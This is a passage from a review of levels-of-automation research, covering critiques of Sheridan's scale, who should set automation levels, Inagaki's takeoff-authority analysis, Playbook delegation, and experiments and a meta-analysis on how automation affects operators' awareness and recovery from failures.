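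In their place, the Defense Science Board proposed examining each design in three ways: by considering everyone who uses it, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander; by following how the division of work changes between the start, middle and end of a mission; and by examining trade-offs, such as that between the best performance in expected conditions and the ability to adapt to unexpected ones. The board called this framework a point of departure. It covers a whole mission far better than a single number can, but it has no equivalent of the line between level 5 and level 6, which shows whether the system will act if the operator does nothing.

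### The 2018 exchange

Specialists debated levels of automation in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, responding to a paper by Kaber. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber noted several criticisms of levels, including that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. Kaber proposed giving designers a more detailed description of how each level affects people's performance, workload and situation awareness, in normal conditions and when something goes wrong.

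Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, report that Kaber defended levels because they are "handy" and because they are the best that researchers have to offer designers, who should not lose them before a replacement exists. Jamieson and Skraaning reject both reasons, chiefly because they doubt that levels predict how people perform in complex work. They also describe a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, where a speaker whose technical group had been considering levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone in the room found the concept useful. Nobody said yes. This is thin evidence, but the people in the room had an actual design problem to solve.

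Christopher Miller, who studies ways of delegating tasks to machines, objected to the division into discrete steps. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, from Miller's earlier work for the US Air Force, had described a level as a label for a range of roughly similar relationships between people and automation. The label is useful for finding broad patterns in how automation affects performance, as Miller's 2018 article accepted, but it omits details that a designer needs. Suppose that two systems plan an aircraft's route and need the pilot's approval. In one, the computer works out the course and the pilot sets the height. In the other, these subtasks are reversed. Both might be "level 5 for route planning", but a pilot who moved from one to the other would have to find out which subtask was now theirs.

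Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying and elaborating the idea of a degree of automation. This combined measure rises when a function gets a higher level or when automation extends to a later function, such as from analysis to decisions. Kaber's summary of the article adds that the elaboration is needed to explain why people's responses sometimes jump from one level to the next. The measure is useful for researchers who want to compare average effects across many systems. It does not supply what Miller says is missing, because two systems with the same degree of automation can automate different things.

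Mica Endsley replied that levels are useful, but that designers need a broader model that includes the display and the way people interact with the automation. Endsley's slides on this approach, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treat the level as a choice for each function, such as guidance or targeting, that can change over time, which avoids the mistake of giving a whole system one level.

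Another contributor, Neelam Naikar, pointed out that a level describes who does what at present, but an organisation that has to adapt also needs to know who *can* do what. When the automation is flying, the level is the same whether the pilot is well able to take over or has forgotten how.

Sheridan, who began the work on levels, had the most modest ambitions for it. In a passage quoted by EE World, he argued that a science of allocating functions might be unachievable, and that the design of large systems would continue to depend mostly on experience, art and trial and error. His view is hard to reconcile with the hope in the 2000 paper of giving designers an objective basis, but it is consistent with the defence that levels are a vocabulary.

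### Why the scale is still in use

Researchers still use the scale as a vocabulary for describing systems. In *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance*, Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the ten levels to classify 36 systems that help people analyse data through charts and other visuals. They found only five levels in use, from offering every option to acting and then informing the user. In 20 of the 36 systems, the computer offers a few options. This reveals a large range of designs that hardly anyone has tried, which would have been difficult to describe without a common scale.

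The review also illustrates the critics' complaints. One system, Dupo, suggests several designs for a chart but has a simplified module that suggests only one, so it operates at two levels. Another, Voyager, automatically decides every detail of a chart and presents the result. Monadjemi and colleagues class this as acting and then informing the user, which is level 7. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in combat aircraft is also level 7, even though a pilot cannot ignore a climb the way an analyst can ignore an unwanted chart.

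### Two systems at level 6

A chart and an aircraft differ partly in their stakes, so a fairer test compares two systems that do the same job at the same level. Suppose two air traffic control centres have tools for resolving conflicts between aircraft. In both, the computer chooses an instruction and sends it to the pilot after 30 seconds unless the controller objects.

| | First centre | Second centre |
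|---|---|---|
| **Where the warning appears** | Beside the two aircraft on the radar display, with a sound | As a new line in a list of messages |
| **What the controller sees** | The conflict, the proposed turn, the reason for it and two alternatives | The proposed turn |
| **What happens after a veto** | The controller can send an alternative by pressing a key | The controller has to work out another solution |

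Both tools are at level 6, and both give controllers the same 30 seconds to reject an instruction. But in the second centre, a controller may not notice the message, has little information to judge the instruction by, and has an urgent problem to deal with after rejecting it, so many would let a doubtful instruction go through.

Separate levels for the four functions explain part of the difference. The first tool does more analysis because it works out alternatives and displays them. It therefore has more automation than the second and leaves the controller with more power, a combination that Shneiderman says a single line rules out. But none of the four levels captures the position of the warning or the work that follows a veto. A list of what the controller needs from the computer at each step, which Johnson and colleagues recommend, would cover both.

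Even that list covers only one decision at a time. A controller who gets one proposal an hour can spend the full 30 seconds on it, but at four proposals a minute, two countdowns run at once on average, which leaves about 15 seconds for each and no time for anything else. Both cases are level 6. So the scale describes the operator's authority over a decision reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to whether the operator can use that authority.

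### What a single selector can hide

These objections matter more when the level can change during the work, because an operator turning a dial has only the label to go by, without the pages of explanation a designer can add to a vague one.

Under the standard levels for cars, a Level 1 car controls either its speed or its steering, and a Level 2 car controls both. A driver who knows only that the car is at Level 1 does not know which of the two jobs is still theirs. In *Enough Fluff* (2022), William Kaliardos of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows how much detail such a scale leaves out. Kaliardos starts with three driving functions: controlling speed, steering, and responding to objects and events. Each has a normal mode and a fallback mode, each may include checking whether conditions are suitable, and each involves both decisions and actions. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2, or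 24, items. If either the driver or the car could do each one, there would be 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible arrangements. The standard has only six levels, though most of those arrangements would make no sense.

For this reason, according to Kaliardos, the FAA does not use categories of automation when it approves an aircraft design. Its specialists may examine hundreds of functions, checking how each one works and the assumptions about the crew it relies on.

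A 2013 report on flight-deck automation, which Jamieson and Skraaning quote, found that several airlines had begun with rigid policies that arranged automation in a simple hierarchy of levels. But pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently. The airlines concluded from experience that their policies assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist", and changed them so that pilots could use whatever combination suited the situation.

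A selector with a few positions puts separate functions back on a single scale. For example, an air traffic tool might have a dial marked "medium" and "high". At medium, the display highlights the aircraft in a conflict and the computer suggests a solution. At high, the display shows only those aircraft, and the computer sends the instruction once the controller approves it. A controller who turns the dial up to avoid reading out instructions also stops seeing the surrounding traffic, and may not realise that the higher level lets the computer decide which aircraft to show.

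Giving each function its own control would solve this problem, but four functions with three settings each have 81 combinations, which is too many to think about in an emergency. A compromise is to keep a few settings and have the display list what each one hands over or gives back. *Designing by Degree* (Van Tuijn et al., 2026) takes a related approach at the design stage, combining levels with "team design patterns", which are diagrams of how people and machines share roles and responsibilities and coordinate their work.

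Researchers who study adjustable automation face the same difficulty as the operator when one setting changes three functions together. A log might show that people spent most of a shift at the middle setting, but researchers could not tell from it which functions people wanted to hand over and which they handed over only because the setting included them.

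## Arguments about who should set the level

Allocation authority, the power to choose a system's level of automation, can rest with the designer (fixed automation), the system (adaptive) or the user (adaptable). These categories overlap because the designer also shapes the other two. An adaptive system follows rules that a designer wrote, typically that the computer takes over a certain function when a certain event occurs. In an adaptable system, the user can choose only among the levels that a designer has provided.

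Designers have time to calculate which level of automation to use, but they have to decide before the situation arises. Users can see the situation and know what they want, but they are often busy. A computer can react faster than either, though it may surprise the people who depend on it.

### Calculating who should respond to a failure

A designer choosing between a person and a machine can compare the consequences of their mistakes. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for doing this when the task is to detect a failure. Either the person or the machine can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. The criterion requires both error rates for each, the probability of a failure, the harm from wrong decisions, and the benefit from right ones.

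Without the benefits, the calculation is:

Expected cost = p × m × Cm + (1 − p) × f × Cf

Here p is the probability of a failure, m is the share of failures missed, and f is the share of normal cases that cause a false alarm. Cm is the cost of a miss, and Cf is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving out the benefits makes little difference to the method, because adding a benefit for catching a failure has the same effect on the comparison as raising the cost of a miss by the same amount.

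In an invented example, one case in 100 is a failure, and missing one causes a loss of 1,000. The machine misses 5% of failures and raises a false alarm in 3% of normal cases. The person misses 20% of failures but raises a false alarm in only 0.5% of normal cases. If a false alarm causes a loss of 10, the machine's expected loss per case is 0.80 (0.50 from misses and 0.30 from false alarms) and the person's is 2.05, so the machine should respond. If a false alarm causes a loss of 100, the machine's expected loss rises to 3.47 and the person's to only 2.50, so the person should respond. The better choice changes from the machine to the person when the loss from a false alarm reaches about 61.

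The machine and the person are equally good at the task in both cases. Only the stakes have changed, and a list of what people and machines each do better, such as Fitts's, does not include stakes. False alarms matter a lot here because there are 99 normal cases for every failure.

Sheridan and Parasuraman note that the method can also compare modes of automation. With the same invented numbers, two ways of combining the person and the machine do better than either alone, assuming their mistakes are independent.

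| Who can trigger the response | Failures missed | False alarms | Expected cost if a false alarm costs 10 | Expected cost if a false alarm costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 5% | 3% | 0.80 | 3.47 |
| Person alone | 20% | 0.5% | 2.05 | 2.50 |
| Either one | 1% | 3.5% | **0.45** | 3.55 |
| Only both together | 24% | 0.015% | 2.40 | **2.41** |

The last row resembles level 5, where the computer acts only if the person approves. Its advantage depends on the person checking independently. If the person approves everything, the result is the same as for the machine alone.

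The right answer can also change during a shift, so a fixed allocation that is right on average can be wrong for part of the day. Suppose a false alarm costs 100, so the person should normally respond. If bad weather doubles the probability of a failure to 2%, the machine becomes the better choice, at 3.94 against 4.49. The machine is also slightly better if the person tires and starts missing 30% of failures.

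Designers also have to decide what to minimize when they choose a level. Inagaki describes a simulation in which Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared levels 5, 6 and 7 during an emergency at a nuclear power plant, where the operator and the automation had to shut off the coolant flow in one pipe. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the job, but level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. Designers could not determine from the calculation whether time or mental load mattered more.

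### When events are too fast for people

Many designers follow a principle called human-centred automation, under which a person keeps final authority and only a person may change who does what. Inagaki considers the principle reasonable but denies that it holds at every moment. Inagaki judges that levels 1 to 5 respect the principle and that levels 6 and above break it.

The main example is an engine failure while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway. Below a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions, the pilot should abandon the takeoff. At or above V1, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start to slow the aircraft by pulling back the throttles.

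Inagaki built a probabilistic model of this decision. In the model, the sensor can give a false alert. The pilot can misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure. The pilot can also hesitate, unsure whether to believe the alert. The harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. Inagaki then calculated the expected loss after an alert, first with the pilot in charge and then with the computer in charge.

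The result was that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. Far below V1, the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the situation. This makes sense because a brief hesitation matters little when plenty of runway remains, but near V1 it can use up the distance the aircraft needs to stop.

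A designer who wanted the pilot to keep authority throughout would have to change the display. The message "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes misinterpret it. Inagaki proposed showing "Go" or "Abort" as well. But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between the person and the computer.

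A crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 supports a milder form of the argument. When the ground-proximity warning sounded, the pilots of a Boeing 757 immediately tried to climb but did not retract the speed brake they had extended to descend. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. Pilots have hardly any reason to want maximum thrust and the speed brake at once, so the computer would have been completing their decision to climb, not overruling it.

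Inagaki has since applied this reasoning to drivers who misjudge what is happening on the road, in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (2011). In *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (2012), Inagaki and Sheridan argue that whether people must have final authority depends on the context.

The argument is convincing, but it only justifies giving a computer authority over one function for a few seconds, in conditions designers can specify in advance. Letting a computer decide all day how much work an air traffic controller should do needs a different justification.

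### Letting the system manage workload

The usual justification for letting the system set the level is workload. The system takes over functions when the operator has too much to do and returns them when the operator has too little. It can decide when to switch based on events, such as the start of an attack, on measurements of the operator, such as heart rate or performance, or on a model that predicts when the operator will struggle. Events are the simplest to detect but give little information about how a particular person is coping. Measurements give more, but operators may dislike constant monitoring, and the measurements may show a problem only after it has begun.

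There is some evidence that this works. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, describes an experiment in which military air traffic controllers had a tool for planning descents. Their workload was lower when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. In another experiment, people supervised a drone and a ground robot. If they noticed fewer than half of the changes on a map, the computer took over identifying targets. They then noticed more changes than people who got the same help regardless of how they were doing.

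Both were simulations, and performance-based rules may be too slow outside the laboratory. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that measuring performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes. Inagaki also cites an experiment in which switching a tracking task between manual and automatic control too often disrupted performance. The task switched every 15, 30 or 60 seconds.

The main objection to letting the computer set the level is unpredictability. Operators who don't know when the computer will take over a function or return it have to keep track of the computer as well as the work. Even a small misunderstanding can be dangerous. In Inagaki's example, a car with adaptive cruise control is following another car when a third cuts in between them. A driver who wrongly believes the system has detected the third car may wait for the system to brake instead of braking.

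Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommended that designers begin with systems that leave authority with the operator. The computer could ask permission to take over a function, or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects. It could act without permission only to protect the crew or in similar safety situations. The first two options apply levels 5 and 6 of the decision scale to the decision about who does the work. Authority over allocation can therefore vary by degree, like authority over any other decision. The recommendation treats level 6 as leaving authority with the operator, whereas Inagaki counts it as taking final authority away.

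### Checking the rules in advance

Designers of a system that takes control under certain conditions need to know whether those conditions are right. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) propose a mathematical way to check this for human-centred cyber-physical systems (HCPS), in which people and software jointly control a machine. The paper defines each level by the actions available to the software. For example, the software might only be able to warn a driver at one level, but be able to both warn and brake at another.

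They then treat the task as a game. The software chooses its actions, and its opponent is everything it does not control, including the driver. The software has a winning strategy if it can avoid every unsafe state whatever the opponent does within the rules of the model. If it has no such strategy, the designer can give it more actions or model the driver in more detail, and try again.

Hajnorouzi and colleagues simulated a single-lane road where one car follows another that keeps changing speed. They used an established computer model of human thinking as the driver and derived a much simpler model with 13 states from it. The software had a winning strategy, which was to leave the driver alone when the gap was safe, give a hint when the risk was low, and brake when a collision was close. At one point the driver chose to accelerate and the software braked instead.

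The guarantee applies to the simplified driver, which only approximates the full model, let alone a person. Hajnorouzi and colleagues planned to use failures in tests with the full model to improve the simplified one, but had not yet done so. The method also deals with decisions that take a few seconds, so it cannot show how years of assisted driving would affect a driver's skill.

### Delegating with a playbook

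Letting the user set the level makes the automation more predictable, because the level changes only when the user changes it. But choosing the level adds to the user's work. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe this as a trade-off between unpredictability and workload, and credit the point to a 2007 article by Miller and Parasuraman. To reduce the workload, Miller and Parasuraman proposed letting people instruct machines the way they instruct experienced colleagues.

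Drones were one reason to want this. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, reported that each drone then flying over Afghanistan was said to need four or five people to control it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted one person to control at least five drones. Miller and colleagues based their interface on American football, where the quarterback directs the whole attack while also playing in it. The quarterback can do this because every player has learned the same plays and knows what to do when a play's name is called.

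Their delegation interface, called Playbook, replaces the players' shared knowledge with a shared task model, an outline of tasks and subtasks that the operator and the software use. In one example, a ground attack must include flying in, attacking the target and flying out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's defences, for which the outline lists three methods. Under the outline, the software must be given a target but may choose the route.

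In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller describes how an operator would use a prototype to plan an attack on an airfield. The operator selects the "Airfield Denial" play and marks the target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point on a map. They can then press "Finish Plan" and let the software work out the rest, or they can first choose the aircraft, specify that they fly in formation, or set points along the route. The software reports when a plan is impossible, for instance because the aircraft don't have enough fuel to reach the target. In extreme cases, five selections are enough to produce a plan for several aircraft.

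In Miller's scheme, operators can give five kinds of instruction: a goal, a plan, something to avoid, something to include, or a set of general priorities. The Playbook prototypes handled plans and things to include.

With this design, the user sets the level by choosing how much detail to put in the instructions. A user who only names a play leaves nearly every decision to the software, while one who specifies each point on the route leaves very few. The user delegates named tasks and can see what each contains, which a dial marked "medium" and "high" would not show.

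The amount of detail does not determine whether the software needs permission to act. The prototypes mostly kept the permission requirement constant, with the software submitting its plan for approval before or during execution. In a later paper, Miller proposed letting the supervisor choose among seven degrees of authority, from full to none, and vary them within a task. For a mission to photograph a target, the software might need approval to launch an aircraft, have full authority over the route, and only recommend how to take the picture. The supervisor could also limit resources, letting the software use the company's own drone freely but requiring permission for one that belongs to the battalion. The operator would not control some limits, such as a military rule that a person must always approve the release of weapons.

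Miller and colleagues argue that people can be in charge of a team of drones without controlling every action. They expected operators to stay aware of the situation by helping to create, review and monitor the plans. This was reasonable, but an operator who calls a play and presses "Finish Plan" has done very little to create the plan. Early experiments with delegation were encouraging, though Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo wanted to know whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress.

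### What delegation leaves out

In *Delegation and transparency*, Miller (2014) argues that delegation saves work only if the supervisor gives up some authority and some knowledge, and that automation cannot save people mental effort if they must be aware of everything it is doing and why. The right to override does not fully make up for this loss, because a supervisor may intervene too late or destabilise the system by intervening.

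Short instructions also depend on unstated assumptions. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of a "Hail Mary", a football play in which several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. Nobody has to tell the players not to shoot their opponents, even though shooting them might help the play succeed. Software at the time had little common sense of this kind. Miller wanted designers to build in more of it, so that the software would warn the pilot before starting a play that would leave a drone dangerously low on fuel. Even so, the instructions and the unstated assumptions can combine in unexpected ways, and Miller concludes that delegation "is not a panacea".

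In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett warns that people can end up supervising machines that act on their own, while keeping a responsibility for safety that they cannot delegate. Her main complaint is that most autonomous systems cannot detect when they have reached their limits and call for help. Playbook partly addresses this by reporting impossible plans, but its reports cover only the limits its designers included.

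### The circularity objection

A deeper problem with user-set levels is that people may be least able to choose a level when the choice matters most, partly because of the effort involved. William Rouse, who helped to develop adaptive automation, argued in 1988 that anyone with enough spare capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. An overloaded operator, who does need the aid, has no time to set it up.

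The experiments that Inagaki reviews give this some support. Harris, Hancock and Arthur found that tired people were less likely to switch automation on, even when they were supposed to use it. Another study found that when workload changed suddenly, letting people choose could be less beneficial than letting the computer choose. But in a third, people managed one task more efficiently when they could decide whether to automate another task. The effort of choosing therefore seems to be a serious problem mainly for people who are tired or caught by surprise.

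To choose a level well, users need situation awareness and the skill to do the work themselves, but long periods at a high level of automation gradually erode both. Their next choice is then less informed, and they have more reason to leave the level high, which erodes their awareness and skill further.

This can happen even if every choice is sensible. In the invented example above, with false alarms costing 100, the person was the better choice when they missed 20% of failures but not when they missed 30%. Someone whose miss rate rose that much from lack of practice would be right to hand the task to the machine, and would then get even less practice.

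Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, distinguishes the level of automation from allocation authority, the power to change that level, which people often confuse. A high level of automation can weaken users' abilities without reducing their authority, so they may still have the power to change the level but no longer be able to use it well. Sheridan also distinguishes adaptive automation in direct control from that in supervisory control. In direct control, lowering the level can mean taking the controls, which requires manual skill. In supervisory control, it may only mean giving more detailed instructions, as in Playbook, which takes less manual skill but still requires the supervisor to understand the situation.

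The objection does not show that the designer or the system should set the level instead. Operators lose the same skills under a fixed high level, and when an adaptive system returns a function to them, they are equally out of practice. These alternatives do, however, remove the operator's need to judge when to change the level.

Users can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing in advance. With the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a system for US Army helicopters, the crew could decide before a mission which conditions would trigger the automation. This gave them time to think, but they had to predict what would happen, as a designer does. Alternatively, the system could suggest a change of level and let the user accept or reject it. The user would no longer have to notice that a change was needed, but would still have to respond at a busy moment.

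Neither approach keeps skills from fading. To maintain them, designers could require Bainbridge's regular periods of hands-on control, whatever level users prefer. Users would lose a little of their allocation authority, and the work might go less well during those periods than under machine control.

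## Experiments with fixed levels

The case for adjustable automation assumes that a high level of automation leaves people knowing less about a system and less able to take it over. To test this, researchers fix the level, let people work for a while, and then make the automation stop or give wrong advice. Many of these experiments have found some version of the effect, but it is less consistent than summaries usually suggest, and specialists disagree about whether it holds for trained professionals.

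### Taking over when the automation stops

Endsley and Kiris concluded from their 1995 experiment with a failing navigation aid that intermediate levels of automation best preserved people's awareness and ability to recover. Participants' workload ratings did not vary with the level, so those who lost awareness did not find the job easier.

Endsley then worked with Kaber on a ten-level scale, which is set out in full in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997). The scale divides work into monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out, and each level assigns these tasks to the person, the computer, or both. The person does all the monitoring at level 1, the computer does all of it at level 10, and they share it at every level in between.

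| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
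| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

From level 7 to level 8, the person no longer chooses among the options but again helps generate them, so automation does not increase steadily along the scale.

Thirty university students tried the levels in a simulation. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Students received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for any that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. Each of the four trials lasted ten minutes. In two of them, the automation cut out three times at random, for a minute each. In the other two, the simulation froze three times for awareness probes.

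While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made the decisions and the computer helped to carry them out. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), the full report of the experiment, found that performance was worse when the students and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

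But students recovered worst from failures at levels 3 and 8, where they could queue boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggest that this kept their minds on future tasks, so they were slow to react when they had to attend to the current one. Students who still helped eliminate each box recovered better. Levels 2 and 3 are adjacent and differ only in who carries out the action, yet students recovered much better at level 2.

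The awareness results contradict the 1995 experiment. Students understood the situation better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer selected the option or shared the selection with them, than at the other levels, including manual control. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to students having less time to look at the boxes when they had to monitor, plan and choose. The difference appeared only in questions about what the situation meant, not in those about what was on the screen or what would happen next.

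A third experiment gave a more regular result. In 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley had people operate a simulated remote-controlled robot. With more automation, people did somewhat better in normal operation and reported much less workload, but they knew less about the state of the task and performed worse when they had to take over by hand.

### Wrong information and wrong advice

Automation can also give wrong output while it keeps running. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury tested this with a simulated air-defence task in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. The computer gave some participants only the status of an aircraft, such as friendly or hostile, and gave others a recommendation about what to do. Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information.

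Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar difference in 2007, in a simulated military targeting task. When the aid was usually right, its mistakes reduced users' accuracy more if it recommended decisions than if it supplied information. When the aid was wrong more often, both kinds of mistake hurt accuracy.

A plausible reason is that someone who reads that an aircraft is hostile still has to decide what to do, and may look at the evidence while deciding, whereas someone who reads "engage" only has to agree. This supports the advice in the 2000 model to automate information more freely than decisions.

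Leaving the last step to a person may also help. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which people performed a targeting task by hand, with partial automation or with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, but the person controlled the release of the weapon. People steered more accurately with either kind of automation than without it, and they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The faster responses show that people were more alert under partial automation, but not that they would have refused to fire at a target the computer had misidentified.

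### Combining 18 experiments

Single experiments of this kind are small and can have opposite results, as those on awareness did. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey did a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation.

They first ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, a measure that combines level and function. No experiment compared a high level of automation on an early function with a low level on a later one, a pair that would have been impossible to rank.

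Onnasch and colleagues then ranked the conditions in each experiment by their results. They gave two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant, and otherwise treated them as tied, because few of the original reports gave effect sizes. For each experiment, they calculated how closely the two rankings matched using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to +1. With three degrees of automation, tau is 1 if performance improved significantly from each degree to the next, and 0.82 if it was significantly better only at the highest. They counted tau as 0 if nothing differed significantly.

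| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation rises |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Other tasks while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore went with better routine work and worse recovery. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In the telerobot experiment, a typical case, the values were +0.32 for routine work, −0.41 for recovery, −0.78 for workload and −0.63 for awareness.

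The benefit to routine work is the best supported of these results. Awareness fell in five experiments, did not change significantly in four and rose in two, and the average effect was only just statistically significant. The average effect on workload was not quite significant.

The meta-analysis also cast doubt on the idea that medium levels are best. It found no threshold below which designers could add automation without worsening recovery from failures. An Idaho laboratory later compared four conditions and also found that manual control was worse than automation in normal operation but better after a failure.

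The sharpest loss came when automation began to select actions as well as analyse information. In the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of that boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for manual work after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that if recovery matters, people should keep some role in both choosing and carrying out actions.

The −0.90 is uncertain because only two of the six experiments measured manual work after a breakdown, one by Manzey and colleagues (−0.82) and one by Reichenbach and colleagues (−1). It is still reasonable to expect trouble at the boundary, since the experiments on wrong advice also suggest it, but two experiments are too few to show how steep the drop is.

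The method has other limits:

- Tau measures how consistently results go in one direction, not how large they are. An experiment with two conditions scores −1 whether recovery took one second longer or a minute longer.
- It misses patterns that do not rise or fall steadily. Endsley and Kaber's experiment scores only +0.03 for recovery, although recovery was clearly worse from some levels than from others.
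- The awareness measure includes indirect signs, such as following wrong advice without noticing. Some of the "loss of awareness" is therefore poor performance with faulty automation, counted under another name.

One entry in the meta-analysis also looks wrong. It gives Endsley and Kaber's experiment a tau of +0.80 for workload, meaning that workload rose strongly with automation, but Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the computer took over the selection of options. If the sign is a mistake, correcting it changes the average for workload from −0.24 to about −0.38, which makes the evidence that automation reduces workload somewhat stronger.

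### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

To support their doubts about levels in complex work, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that those four show no clear pattern. More automation went with better routine performance among airline pilots in a full simulator (+1), but with worse performance among military personnel planning routes for drones (−0.82). The other two, one with military personnel and one with air traffic controllers, scored zero. The three experiments that measured awareness all scored zero for it.

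A score of zero, meaning no effect, is hard to interpret in experiments this small. The drone-routing experiment had six participants, and the other military experiment had three for each level. In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with 20 controllers, people detected conflicts between aircraft less well with an unreliable aid than by hand, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so the meta-analysis had to score it as no effect. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment did find that pilots performed worse when the automation was wrong, so the problem can affect professionals too.

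Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four earlier studies in nuclear simulators. Two of them are directly relevant to recovery.

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators seemed to have lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which operators had kept track of it. After experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. But the study had no condition with less automation, so it could not show whether a lower level would have been better.

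*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) gives the full report of a better test, an experiment from 2002. Eight licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in four conditions, one manual and the others with a computer system that automated the procedures to different degrees. During the work, a valve in the plant failed to close. With more automation, the crews' response to the fault and their workload did not change, and their situation awareness rose.

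Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, for five reasons.

The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself stops or gives wrong instructions. This experiment did not test that, because the valve broke but the computer system that guided the crews kept working. A better aid could easily help a crew handle a broken valve.

The awareness measure was doubtful because operators judged how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

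Unlike the performance results, the operators' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, and the effect was statistically clear. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge in their 2018 slides that these ratings support the lumberjack model, but they gave more weight to the performance results in their article.

**There were few crews.** With eight, the experiment could have missed a real difference in how they handled the fault.

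**Nobody measured routine performance.** A trade-off has two sides, and this experiment measured only one.

The first objection is the most debatable. Operators need to handle faults in the plant as well as in the software, and automation often goes wrong because something it depends on, such as a sensor, has failed. But the other four are serious. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that null results are still informative, and that they suspect any effect outside the laboratory is trivially small. Results from eight crews cannot establish that, but they do show that a designer should not assume a correlation from student experiments holds in a control room.

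Another of the reanalysed studies, in a French simulator in 2002, found half of the predicted pattern. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect awareness, workload or the response to failures. The participants, mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone instead of in crews and could ignore the automated procedures. Hall and colleagues (2023) later compared computer-based nuclear procedures and found some benefit from a version that displayed plant readings but did not include the controls.

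### What people do with the spare attention

Awareness rose with automation in the nuclear experiment and in Endsley and Kaber's. It also rose with automation in a 2025 experiment at Oklahoma State University, which varied both the level and the reliability of the automation.

Forty-five participants did four jobs at once in a simplified flight simulation. They kept a marker on target, watched gauges and lights, answered radio calls, and managed fuel pumps. Each person worked for six minutes at each of five levels, from fully manual to fully automated. The automation was 50% reliable for one group, 70% for another and 99% for the last. The participants knew it was imperfect but not which group they were in. Only the automation that kept the marker on target failed, and a signal appeared on the screen each time it did.

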